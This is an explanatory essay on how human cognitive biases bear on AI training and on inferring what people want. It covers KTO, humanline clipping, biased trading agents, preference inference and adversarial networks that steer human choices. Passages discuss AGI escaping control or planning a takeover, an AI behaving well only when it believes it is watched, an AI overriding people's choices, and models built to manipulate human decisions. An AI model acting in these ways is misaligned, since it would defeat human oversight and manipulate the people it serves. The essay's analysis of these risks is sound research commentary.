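KTO also contains less of prospect theory than its name suggests. By default, λ_D and λ_U are equal, so there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones or up to 1.5 times as much, which is the reverse of loss aversion, except for tasks such as avoiding toxic language. In one test, they gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the average human λ of about 2. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Doubling the weight of good answers also lowered it, to 45.3%. (Even this isn't quite loss aversion, because the weights depend on an answer's label and not on whether r is above or below z₀.)

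Replacing the S-shaped value function with a straight line reduced accuracy on the same tasks to 6.1%, and replacing it with a curve like the one in DPO, which doesn't level off for bad outcomes, reduced it to 43.2%. Ethayarajh and colleagues take such results as a sign that human-like value functions help. But a curve that levels off also limits the damage from wrong labels, and an engineer could choose it for that reason without relying on prospect theory.

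"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that DPO and PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, belong to a family it calls "human-aware losses", and suggests that this partly explains why these methods work. However, the definition requires only a reference point and a value function that never decreases, so a loss can qualify with neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. The paper compared two methods inside the family with two outside it, and these methods also differ in other ways.

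*MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes a later method with real loss aversion. When a model is trained to follow several instructions at once, breaking an instruction changes the model more than an equally large success does. Even here, the stated benefit is more stable training when all the answers to a prompt score about the same.

### Why humanline adds probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people never see the full range of answers a model could give. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, bring it back to explain why "online" training works better than "offline" training. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers from other models and needs much less computation.

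Their explanation is that training should draw answers in proportion to how likely people *perceive* them to be. They prove that the closer the training distribution is to this perceived distribution, the smaller the possible error in estimating how much people value the model's output. Online answers are sampled from the model's current probabilities, so they roughly follow the perceived ones. Offline answers come from better or worse models and can be far from the perceived distribution. By this reasoning, online answers still aren't ideal, because people overweight extreme outcomes.

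A long answer has a tiny probability p, and for small p the weighting function w(p) is close to p^γ. Since p^γ splits into a product over the answer's tokens (words or word pieces), Liu and colleagues can imitate the distortion one token at a time. They reject tokens whose probability ratio between the model and the reference falls below a random threshold, and γ determines how the thresholds vary. If the thresholds don't vary, they become a fixed cut-off, and adding a second cut-off for the inverse ratio gives a permitted range, as in the clipping that PPO and GRPO already use.

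GRPO is a simpler relative of PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Each token then contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Clipping means replacing any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. (The range can vary, but this is a common choice.)

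Humanline makes two changes to a method such as DPO, KTO or GRPO:

- Every k steps, the reference model receives the weights that the model had just before its latest update. The standard of comparison therefore moves along with the training.
- The procedure clips every token's ratio before it enters the loss. The limits can be asymmetric, but the range that worked best, 0.22 to 4.48, is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. GRPO then applies its own clipping as well.

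### One token through the clipping rule

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the model in training gives it 60%, so ρ = 6. The effect depends on whether the whole answer scored above or below its group:

| | Good answer (A = 1) | Bad answer (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | min(6, 1.2) = 1.2 | min(−6, −1.2) = −6 |
| Humanline GRPO | min(4.48, 1.2) = 1.2 | min(−4.48, −1.2) = −4.48 |

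For the good answer, both versions give 1.2. Training has already raised the token's probability enough that a slight change in it doesn't alter this number, so the token has no effect on the update.

The methods differ on the bad answer. In ordinary GRPO, the −6 still depends on ρ, so the token strongly pushes the model to lower that token's probability. Humanline has already cut ρ to 4.48, so the result is a constant and the token contributes nothing to the update. For GRPO, the extra clipping therefore matters only when a token's probability has changed by a factor of more than about 4.5 in either direction. DPO and KTO have no clipping of their own, so humanline's clipping just lowers the log ratio from ln 6 = 1.79 to 1.5.

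### What humanline gains

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions, and a stronger model judged its answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of comparisons it won, adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer long answers:

| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
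| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, and adding humanline to offline training closed the gap. Humanline GRPO took only about twice as long as offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than twelve times as long. Adding humanline to online training helped only slightly.

Without the adjustment for length, the results vary more between methods. GRPO comes within a point of online training and DPO closes a little over half the gap, but KTO only rises from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% online. One reason is that humanline KTO produced much shorter answers. It reached 20.3% when trained on answers from another model, Gemma 2 9B, so the method does not always fail this way.

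With the larger Gemma 2 27B, humanline DPO matched online training on the adjusted measure when the offline answers came from Gemma 2 9B, but not when they came from Llama 3 8B. Offline answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability also make poor training data. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the match with online training as an empirical regularity that is not guaranteed.

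In the mathematics experiment, a program checked Qwen2.5 1.5B's final answers during training. Ordinary online training collected new answers at every step. The humanline version collected 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, so the total amount of data was the same. Both scored 59.3% on the test problems, whereas ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it also collected answers only every 64 steps. Less frequent sampling saves time because the model can write new answers while training continues on the old ones. However, updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, so it had to be updated less often, every 12 to 24 steps.

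### Does it work because it resembles human perception?

The experiments show that the two changes help, but the evidence that they help because people misjudge probabilities is much weaker. Liu and colleagues assume that the distortion Tversky and Kahneman measured for money has the same shape for text. They say that measuring the distortion for text directly is infeasible because a model can choose among so many possible tokens. In the earlier paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues called the value function for money "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

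The proof that clipping is a special case of probability weighting shows that clipping belongs to a family that also includes the human distortion, but not that clipping distorts probabilities as people do. In the version based on human perception, the thresholds follow a Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters is 1, and the other, γ, lies between 0 and 1 for most people. To get ordinary clipping, the proof lets both parameters vary freely and then grow without limit. The result keeps nothing of the human curve, and the same steps could produce almost any other clipping range.

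The main rival explanation for humanline's success is that clipping keeps training stable, which is why PPO's developers introduced it. As a model changes, an older version's answers become less representative of what it would write now, and a large update based on them can do harm. If this explanation is right, clipping should help whenever the data are out of date, even if no human judgement is involved. The best clipping range should depend on how old the data are, and other ways of removing harmful updates should work as well.

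Several experiments fit these predictions. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports GRPO runs on GSM8K with answers up to 32 updates old. With clipping, accuracy was 52.1% to 53.8%, compared with 52.6% for fresh answers. Without clipping, it was 46.3% to 49.1%.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went as far as 1,024 updates. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training was stable but stopped improving early because clipping removed too much useful signal. A range of 0 to 5 worked well at first, but training later collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that the model had since made extremely unlikely. The rest of such an answer follows text the model would hardly ever write, yet it still influences training. Dropping these answers required no theory of perception, and their method then matched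 or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and finished training about 1.5 times as fast on average.

Humanline's range of 0.22 to 4.48 lies between the two ranges that Tian and colleagues tried. It may work because it also keeps more of the signal than the usual range while still blocking the most extreme changes. *BAPO* (2025) offers another explanation that doesn't involve human perception: old data make the model's answers less varied and upset the balance between tokens from good and bad answers.

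If the perceptual explanation is right, a training rule closer to the human distortion should work better, but the available evidence doesn't support this. Liu and colleagues also tried random thresholds, which keep more of the theory, but these did no better than fixed clipping and were less stable. Win rates for humanline DPO stayed between 22.6% and 24.8% across five clipping ranges. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which has more to do with the reference point of prospect theory than with probability weighting. The mathematics result is also hard to explain through perception, because a program that checks answers has no distorted sense of probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is still in language, which is a human creation, but this would apply to almost anything a language model does.

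Stability currently explains more of the results with fewer assumptions, but this doesn't rule out a perceptual effect, and Liu and colleagues present their account as complementary to the technical ones. A direct test would measure how people judge the probability of different answers, then compare a loss built on their curve with losses built on other curves.

Developers can use the technique without accepting the theory. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh notes that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, was trained with a combination of online and humanline training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a related step that ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, and explains it as a way to keep training stable when answers come from older versions of the model.

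### A biased loss does not make a biased model

In KTO and humanline, the bias affects how much each answer or token contributes to an update, but the labels and rewards still determine what counts as a good answer. The methods therefore do not teach a model to make human errors. If a checking program rewards correct solutions, the model learns to solve problems correctly. The gains and losses in KTO are changes in the probability of an answer, not amounts of money, so the method does not train a model to choose a sure $30 over the gamble worth $60.

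A model trained this way can still pick up biases, for instance from the people who labelled the answers, but so could a model trained with any other loss. Liu et al. and Ethayarajh et al. evaluated the quality of their models' answers, but not how the models chose under risk. Training one copy of a model with KTO and another with DPO, then giving both the same lotteries, would show whether the loss affects such choices.

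### Trading agents with human weaknesses

A bias in the reward has a different effect, because it changes what the agent is trained to maximize. Liu He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, built simple trading agents that buy, sell or hold one asset. The usual reward is the change in the portfolio's value. To add loss aversion, He multiplied every loss by a factor λ between 1 and 3. An agent that learns from this reward is loss averse, since it will give up some profit to avoid losses.

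He modelled overconfidence through exploration, meaning how often the agent tries a random action instead of the one that looks best:

ε = ε₀ × exp(−β × max(0, recent average reward))

After a run of profits, ε falls and the agent relies more on what it already believes, much as a successful trader might.

Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, biased agents did not earn better returns for the risk they took. A moderate λ of 1.5 or 2 brought no consistent improvement over an unbiased agent, and 2.5 or 3 made the results worse. The paper does not report a separate result for overconfidence.

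This experiment couldn't have shown a benefit, though. The only market was a simulated series of 200 prices in which each daily change was random with a mean of zero, so no strategy had a positive expected profit. With a standard deviation of $1, an agent that owns one share gains an average of $0.40 a day from the rises and loses $0.40 from the falls. With λ = 2, this scores as a loss of $0.40 a day, so the best policy is to own nothing and earn nothing, which the agents that lost money had not learned to do.

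Another result suggests that chance played a large part. Agents that started with shares did much better than those that started with cash, probably only because this series of prices happened to rise. The abstract mentions tests in real markets, but the paper reports none. The paper is therefore weak evidence against biased trading agents, and it leaves open whether an agent could profit from *predicting* other traders' biases.

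### Artificial stupidity as a safety measure

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed building human weaknesses into artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Designers already add flaws to machines to make them easier to deal with. Chatbots make typing errors, and enemies in video games miss their first shot to give the player time to react. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that similar limits could keep an AGI from becoming much more capable than people and escaping their control.

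They first propose limiting an AGI's hardware by giving it slow access to its memory, a very small working memory and perhaps only about 10 megabits of storage, a figure they take from Alan Turing. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the system could then hold a copy of Wikipedia. They also suggest preventing the AGI from rewriting its own code.

Then they list 14 cognitive biases that might make an AGI safer. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, would stop it from planning a successful takeover. Omission bias and status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things as they are. Because of the spotlight effect, it would overestimate how closely people were watching and so behave well even when they weren't. They justify each bias in a sentence or so and report no experiment.

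Most of the biases on this list can also do harm. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect confirmation bias to strengthen an AGI's belief that it should help people, but it would strengthen a harmful belief just as much. Conservatism would preserve the AGI's first values whether or not the designers got them right. An AGI that underestimates difficulties might fail at a takeover, but it might also be more willing to attempt one, and it would make worse plans for a power grid or a hospital. Omission bias doesn't prevent harm caused by inaction, and Cheung and colleagues found that assistants already favour inaction more than people do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves say that designers must add biases cautiously because some lead to irrational behaviour.

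Trazzi and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that an AI this limited may not be capable of general intelligence, that preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and that their design cannot be extended to a safe superintelligence. The storage limits look unrealistic now. At 16 bits per parameter, the small Qwen model from the humanline experiments needs about 2,400 times the suggested 10 megabits, and the Llama model behind Centaur takes up about 140 gigabytes. Human-level ability also does not guarantee safety. Ordinary people manipulate each other without being superintelligent, so an AGI of this kind might talk people into changing its code, although Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that it could not.

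Competition is another obstacle. In an online discussion of the proposal, *Building safer AGI by introducing artificial stupidity*, a commenter objected that it would work only if everyone adopted it, but each laboratory would want its AI to be slightly smarter than its competitors'. The reply was that the limits are meant to contain an AI during safety tests, not to restrict every AI permanently. This makes the proposal more practical, but tests of a weakened system may not show what the full version would do. When Trazzi and Yampolskiy returned to the idea in a journal article, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), they kept the hardware limits but left out the list of biases.

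## Inferring what people want from flawed choices

People's choices are an AI system's main evidence of what they want, so a system that serves people needs to allow for their weaknesses, though it doesn't need to share them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, as most people do. An AI that treats errors as random can't tell whether the student did that, or overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An AI that assumes the wrong bias could do worse. If it assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures, it might infer that they enjoy writing all night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

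### A refused bet

Suppose a woman refuses a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. The toss is worth $25 on average, so a learner that assumes near-rational choice may infer that she cares little for money or dislikes betting. A learner that models loss aversion weights the loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain and values the toss at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5. (This leaves out the other parts of prospect theory.) Under this model, someone with an ordinary desire for money would refuse the toss.

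The Boltzmann formula shows how far apart the two learners end up. Let β be 1, and suppose there are only two possibilities: she values money highly, so that $10 is worth one point to her, or she barely cares, so that one point takes $100. The chance that she refuses is then:

| | She values money highly | She barely cares about money |
|---|---|---|
| Near-rational choice | 8% | 44% |
| Loss-averse choice | 98% | 59% |

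If both possibilities start out equally likely, the first learner puts the probability that she barely cares about money at 85% after one refusal and over 99% after three. The second learner instead puts the probability that she values money highly at 82% after three refusals. If she is loss averse and values money highly, more data only makes the first learner more confident in the wrong answer.

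*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Those errors tend to fade with experience, but a loss-averse person may still refuse a coin-toss bet after being offered it many times.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

However long a learner watches a person, it can't work out both their biases and their goals without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner p contains all of the person's biases and turns those wants into behaviour, π = p(R). The learner is given π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never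 arise, and has to find p and R.

Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. But some absurd explanations are very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
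- The person wants to do exactly what she does. Her actual action scores 1 in every situation, every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
- The person hates doing what she does. Her actual action scores −1, every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score.

Running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each of these three adds only a line or two to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length.

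The correct explanation also has a mirror image, in which every score in R and every tendency of p has the opposite sign. In the coin toss example, the mirror image describes a woman who wants to lose money but is so bad at it that she acts just like someone who wants to gain it. An AI that accepted this explanation would help her lose money.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the correct explanation is longer than the absurd ones; the proof does not establish it. A correct account has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to record which tendencies count as biases, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. One can reply that human behaviour may come from wants and planning, in which case the shortest description of the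 behaviour could be one that includes them. In the same way, laws and starting positions describe the motion of the planets much more briefly than a list of every position.

But that reply doesn't rule out the mirror image, because an instruction to pick the lowest score is about as long as an instruction to pick the highest. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

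### Assumptions that escape the result

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives, and they often agree.

Shah and colleagues propose three assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which prevents the learner from inventing a new bias for each choice. This is not enough, because someone with the opposite goals who consistently planned against them would make the same choices. The learner must therefore also assume that the person is fairly good at getting what they want, or already know what they want in some tasks. For instance, it could watch a woman play a game that she is clearly trying to win, measure her loss aversion there, and allow for it when interpreting her other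 choices. This works only if her loss aversion is the same in both settings, and people may well have different biases in different areas of life.

Another way to infer what a person wants is to look at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may stay in because she wants Bob's money and the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that pair. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, someone reading the code could tell which reasoning she was using. With a person, researchers would have to know what the activity in her brain represents.

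### Testing people instead of watching them

A system could also set up situations in which biased and unbiased people behave differently. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied this with simulated users who repeatedly choose between options that either give a reward or don't. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and a user recognizes every success but mistakes half the failures for successes. The user perceives a success rate of 80% and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two. When they trained classifiers to tell the users apart, accuracy stayed at 50%.

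They then gave users confirmation bias, so that the more a user believed in an option, the more often they saw its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a poor option forever, but this also makes the bias detectable. When the observer blocks the payments from an option the user believes in, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart fairly reliably.

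This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants payments and that the observer knows how an unbiased user learns. A user who simply enjoyed the option would also keep choosing it and look biased.

The test isn't ready for real users. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive, that tests need the user's consent, and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. They also warn that a user's belief may be correct. In this test, a user who keeps trusting a good option through a run of failures is right about it, because the observer caused the failures.

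### Learning a bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases instead of relying on an assumption about them. They simulated 12 people moving through mazes with good and bad squares. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some couldn't plan far ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The learner watched them, inferred which squares they wanted to reach, and planned a route of its own. The score is the reward it earned for them, as a percentage of the maximum:

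| How the learner modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned planner and goals together, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned planner and goals together, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. This learner recovered almost nothing about what people wanted, but it predicted their behaviour better than the version that started from perfect planning. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of an unbiased person's moves, compared with 64% for the other version. A model can therefore predict behaviour well without correctly inferring people's goals.

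Using a neural network to model planning also reduced accuracy. For an unbiased person, an exact planning program scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. The exact program scored 96% or more with four of the five kinds of biased people, even though it ignored their biases, probably because finding someone's favourite square was usually enough. But it scored only 9% with an unbiased person who made random errors. In these mazes, ignoring random errors did more harm than ignoring bias, though harder tasks might give a different result.

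### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's choices often reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational person's would. A rational person would accept the $25 coin toss whether she valued money highly or barely cared about it, so her choice wouldn't reveal which. A person who errs at random, as in the Boltzmann formula, accepts 92% of the time if she values money highly and 56% if she barely cares about it, so her choices gradually reveal how much she values it.

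Chan and colleagues found the same effect with systematic biases. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and a learner tries to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges in most cases, but goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough. The learner gave the correct preferences an average probability (geometric mean) of 50% after watching the short-sighted driver and 25%, no better than guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

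In small random decision problems, all but one of the irrationalities tested could make behaviour more informative at some strength. The exception was a version of prospect theory's value function, so the loss aversion in the coin toss may not have this advantage.

The benefit also depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would then infer that she likes the small one about as much. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even when the learner had its strength wrong.

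In the coin toss, for example, any λ above 1.5 makes refusal the better choice, so it hardly matters whether the learner uses 2.25 or the average of 1.955 from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. But about half of the Americans in the surveys by Chapman and colleagues were loss tolerant, so a learner that treats everyone as loss averse assumes the wrong type of bias for them.

### How accurate the model of people has to be

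Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred goals. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard someone presses a pedal, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose goals differ so much from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

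This person is highly artificial, however. The construction changes the probabilities only in narrow ranges around the exact actions that the learner happened to see. Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for people who behave more smoothly:

expected squared error in the goals ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on goals. Halving the error in the model halves this limit, but the limit still allows large mistakes if c is very small. The main condition is roughly that making an option more attractive never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

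Their experiments support the reassuring result. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed skilled play could misjudge where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as its model became more like the human players. The comparison used a network trained to imitate all ten players, so the experiment doesn't cover differences between individuals.

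Some wrong assumptions about how people choose matter more than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that inference based on Boltzmann rationality tolerates many departures from the assumed behaviour, while inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the learner can get β completely wrong without harm. In the formula, β multiplies the difference in scores, so doubling β and halving every score gives the same predictions and the same ranking. But common models are not robust to even a slight error about how much people discount the future. This is compatible with the result by Hong and colleagues because they assume that the data identify a single reward function, and the problem with discounting arises when several reward functions explain the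 same behaviour.

### Lowering β for comparisons that look biased

A wrong β is harmless only if it is the same for every choice. Horter and colleagues use this to correct for bias in RLHF. They give each comparison its own β:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The logistic function is the curve σ from KTO. D is the estimated probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias, θ is the threshold at which β equals 0.5, and k sets how sharply it falls. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A comparison with D = 0.2 then gets

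β = logistic(30 × 0.2) = logistic(6) = 0.998

and one with D = 0.8 gets

β = logistic(30 × (−0.4)) = logistic(−12) = 0.000006

When the two answers have equal scores, the second comparison affects the reward model about 160,000 times less than the first, so in practice the method ignores suspicious comparisons.

If three of four raters choose the wrong answer about Linda, that answer wins whatever the fixed value of β. But if the three biased choices have D = 0.8 and the correct one has D = 0.2, only the correct choice has much influence, so the correct answer wins.

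D refers to the answer the rater chose, not to the question, so a rater who answers the Linda question correctly keeps full weight. When Horter and colleagues estimated bias from the question alone, the method did no better than a fixed β.

They used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29 biases after they removed stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. There were no human raters. Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, with three preferring the biased answer for every one that preferred the correct answer. A language model estimated D, and they then trained a reward model and used it to fine-tune Mistral 7B. The table gives the share of correct answers on new questions:

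| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned with a fixed or random β | about 2% | 9% to 10% |
| Fine-tuned with β adjusted for bias | 68% | 49% |

With a fixed β, the model learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Adjusting β prevented this on both datasets. On CogBias, it also clearly improved the model, even though most of the labels were wrong. The BRU result is much weaker. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, and the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant with 21 test questions.

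The average for CogBias combines very different results for different biases. For the 21 that the judging model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The method therefore depends on a judge that already recognises the error, and assistants have biases of their own. Horter and colleagues needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct a judge that systematically picked the wrong answer.

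Real ratings would be a harder test because most prompts don't contain a textbook bias, and nobody knows in advance which raters were influenced by one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions can also shift their preferences systematically. A judge that reads only the question and answers might not detect that a preference came from tiredness or time pressure.

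### Who decides what counts as an error

Any method that discounts some choices as errors can be paternalistic, because someone has to decide which choices count as errors. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. They add that developers shouldn't build human mental shortcuts into a model whose users may accept its answers with little questioning.

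This is a good defence in Linda's case, where the biased answer breaks a law of probability. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy, which is also in BRU. People commit this fallacy when they continue with something because of what they have already spent, but a person who finishes a failing project may instead care about keeping a promise. The coin toss is just as debatable, because refusing serves the woman well if losing $100 would really upset her more than winning $150 would please her.

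Asking people what they consider rational helps, but doesn't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's lotteries. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

If the choices are left uncorrected, the model treats shared errors as wants, so this approach isn't neutral either. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that every system that infers goals from behaviour relies on some assumption about people's errors. Developers can still state their assumption openly so that others can challenge it.

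What the system does with its conclusion also matters. Discounting a rater's comparison changes what a model learns, but users can still reject the model's advice. An AI that acts on a person's behalf could override their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if such an AI only maximises what it believes the person wants, it can achieve more of that goal by taking control whenever the person would choose imperfectly. Their model has no term for self-determination, so it includes no penalty for taking control.

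An assistant can often leave the decision to the person. It could tell the woman that over a hundred of these coin tosses she would win $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing money overall, then ask whether she would accept all hundred. If she refuses, the assistant has more reason to treat her loss aversion as a preference. If she accepts, it can point out that she has been refusing the same bet one toss at a time, and let her decide whether that was a mistake.

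## A model of human choice used to steer people

A model of human error is also useful to someone who wants to steer people toward a particular choice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) paired a network that predicts people's choices with a second network that learned to influence those choices, then tested the pair on real people. They call the second network an adversary, although one version was trained to produce a fair outcome.

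### A predictor and an adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded people doing a task without interference, then trained a small recurrent network to predict their choices. The network keeps a running summary of the person's past actions and rewards and uses it to assign a probability to each possible next action. Like Centaur, this "learner model" was trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, so it is a descriptive model of choice.

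The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. On each trial, the adversary selected which rewards to offer or what to show next, and the learner model responded as a person probably would. The adversary earned points when the response served its goal. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human participants.

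In the final test, real people made the choices instead of the learner model. In two of the three tasks, the model followed each person's choices, updated its summary and passed the summary to the adversary, which set the next reward. The adversary did not have to manipulate any people while it was learning.

| Task | People behind the learner model | People tested | With the adversary | Comparison |
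|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time | 50% (an even split) |
| Holding back a response | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors (random order) |
| Money exchange, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
| Money exchange, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

All four differences were significant at p < 0.001.

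### Steering with equal rewards

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face when the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to one square, both or neither. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and it couldn't change a reward after seeing the choice. Its goal was to get people to pick one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

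It could still do this through timing. As an invented example, suppose the learner model gives the target a 90% chance on 50 of the trials and a 50% chance on the other 50. The adversary places all the rewards for both squares on the 90% trials. On average, the person then finds most of the target's rewards and misses most of the others:

| | Times chosen | Rewards found | Choices that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
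| Target | 70 | 22.5 of 25 | 32% |
| Other square | 30 | 2.5 of 25 | 8% |

In simulations, the adversary refined this tactic. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards when they would go unnoticed. It rewarded the target only now and then, which saved rewards without weakening the preference much, and added more when the simulated person switched away. Some simulated people tended to return to the target right after trying the other square without reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square at that moment.

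People chose the target 70% of the time and the learner model chose it 76.4% of the time, so people were somewhat harder to steer than the model of them. Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split rather than with a control group, so the figure doesn't account for any general preference for one side.

The adversary needed a model of people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value and adjusts the estimate after each reward. This second adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the model trained on people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time.

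It is less clear that the adversary exploits a cognitive bias. In the invented example, the target really does give a reward four times as often when the person picks it, so anyone who assumes that the odds are fixed has a good reason to prefer it. The right adversary steered Q-learners just as easily, though they have no human biases built in. The trick with people who switch straight back is closer to exploiting a bias, because it relies on a habit. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection with known biases to future research. The preference itself doesn't reduce people's rewards, since someone who always chose the same square would get 25 rewards whichever square it was.

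### Causing errors and building trust

In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared on 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how the person was responding. It spread the rare shapes over the session but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

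Average errors rose 23%, from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect is modest, but the adversary had very few ways to influence people. Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only people with fewer than 32 errors, so the figures exclude anyone who was badly confused or not paying attention.

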